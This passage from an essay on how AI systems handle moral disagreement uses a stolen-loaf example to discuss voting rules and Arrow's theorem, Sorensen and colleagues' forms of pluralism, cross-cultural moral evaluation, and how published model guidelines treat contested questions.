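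They illustrate the first task with a system that must decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. Two considerations favour keeping the photograph and one favours removing it, so counting them favours keeping it. If each option is instead judged by its most decisive consideration, both come out negative. So even one person who is sure what matters needs a way to combine the considerations. In a vote, each voter has to do this, and then the voters' conclusions have to be combined too.

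The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can solve that further problem perfectly. When there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order, no rule for producing a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group
- the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two
- no single person always decides the result.

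Head-to-head contests avoid the difficulty in the British example because we assumed that everyone's preferences run along one scale from strict to lenient. But avoiding it is a reason to choose this rule only if the designer is willing to ignore how strongly people feel.

The best reply to Baum and Slavkovik is that every alternative involves similar choices. A designer who builds in Aquinas's theory has to decide how urgent a need must be, and one who treats opinions as evidence has to decide whose opinions are good evidence. As Robinson argues, nobody can design such a system without making contentious moral choices. The objection therefore shows that voting is not neutral, but it does not show that voting is worse than the alternatives.

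Moving the choice may even help, because Anna and Carla, who will probably never agree about the loaf, might agree on who should vote and how to count the votes. They would have to agree before seeing the poll, because afterwards each could work out which rule favours her side. The supermarket could publish the rule and show how often another rule would have led to a different decision. Baum and Slavkovik accept much of this. They want designers to state their assumptions openly and let people challenge them, but they do not reject voting.

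Some decisions should not go to a vote. Baum and Slavkovik, following the economist Amartya Sen, argue that individuals should have the final say over certain matters. Someone who objects to nudity may want their own phone to block it, whatever most people think. In a shared system, a person's role can give them similar authority, as when a doctor overrules medical software. The supermarket's owner might have the right to forgive a theft even if most people wanted the thief prosecuted.

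### Alternatives to a single verdict

Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways a model can handle disagreement besides choosing one verdict. Under *Overton pluralism*, the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. Under *steerable pluralism*, it adapts its answer to a stated view. Under *distributional pluralism*, it gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. The table shows what each might mean for the loaf.

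| Approach | A chatbot's answer | The theft-report model's action |
|---|---|---|
| Show the range | Hunger may justify the theft or only excuse it, and some people blame him because he could have asked | Give a manager the case for each option |
| Adapt to a stated view | According to Aquinas, he did nothing wrong if his need was urgent and he had no other remedy | Apply the supermarket's written policy |
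| Match the population | "Acceptable" in about half of conversations and "unacceptable" in most of the others | Treat about half of such cases leniently, chosen at random |

Showing the range of answers suits someone who wants help thinking, but deciding which answers are reasonable is difficult. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The second test could admit a widespread prejudice, though they allow designers to add restrictions. Listing a fringe view beside a common one can also create a false impression of balance. Stating how much support each answer has could correct this, but Sorensen and colleagues note that doing so is difficult for models.

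A model that adapts to a stated view is useful to people whose values differ from its developer's. But someone must decide which views it may adopt, and a broad label can lead to stereotyping. A user who asks for "the Catholic view" of taking the loaf may get Aquinas's argument, which many Catholics don't know. In the supermarket case, this approach also doesn't settle who may set the policy.

Matching the population's split in opinion is useful for simulating a survey, but Sorensen and colleagues doubt that it suits controlled settings such as customer support. A model that imitates the split gives different people different answers, whereas one that reports a poll gives everyone the same information. If a model handles theft reports by imitating the split, what happens to the man depends on chance.

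Common training methods can make a model's answers less like a population's. Sorensen and colleagues measured the gap between the two before and after developers trained models to follow instructions and human preferences, using a scale where 0 means no difference. For American answers to an international survey, the gap grew from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for Meta's Llama 2 13B. These models are now old, and developers can train for other aims. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system combined separate models of different communities and used another model to summarise their answers.

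Under any of these approaches, someone still has to decide about the man. If the model shows a manager the range of views, the manager has to choose between them. If nobody reads the reports at night, the designer has to choose a default, even if that default is to leave reports unanswered until morning.

### Models used around the world

The problem is larger for a model that people use in many countries. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues argue that moral pluralism requires a new standard for such models. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, quotes their suggestion of a "global initiative for the development of culturally specific evaluations of moral competence". For the food case, testers in Fiji and Los Angeles might accept different ranges of answers. They would still have to decide whose views represent each place, which is Baum's question about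 standing.

Haas and colleagues also want tests of whether a model responds to the right considerations. They note that deceiving someone may be acceptable when planning a surprise party, but is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. The theft-report model's decision may reasonably depend on the man's hunger or the help available to him, but it should not depend on the day of the week. The form of the question should not matter either, yet they cite research in which models gave opposite answers to the same questions when the format changed between multiple choice and a brief open response. People who disagree about the loaf can still agree that a model should pass these tests.

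AI companies have published rules for how their models should handle contested questions. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them to describe significant views fairly and give each attention in proportion to its support. This resembles showing the range of reasonable answers, and weighting views by their support helps avoid false balance. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, compares Claude's position to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant who serves people across deep moral divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer its own opinions on divisive issues. This reticence is mainly for questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, which seems to include the food case.

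A chatbot can withhold its opinion like this more easily than a model that has to close a report or call the police. Anthropic also wants Claude to act in ways that a very wide range of people could reasonably accept, which is closer to Robinson's idea of compromise. That might favour asking the man to pay for the loaf later, if he ever can. But both companies let businesses adjust their models' default behaviour within limits, so a supermarket could instruct the model to report every theft, and the man would have no say in this.
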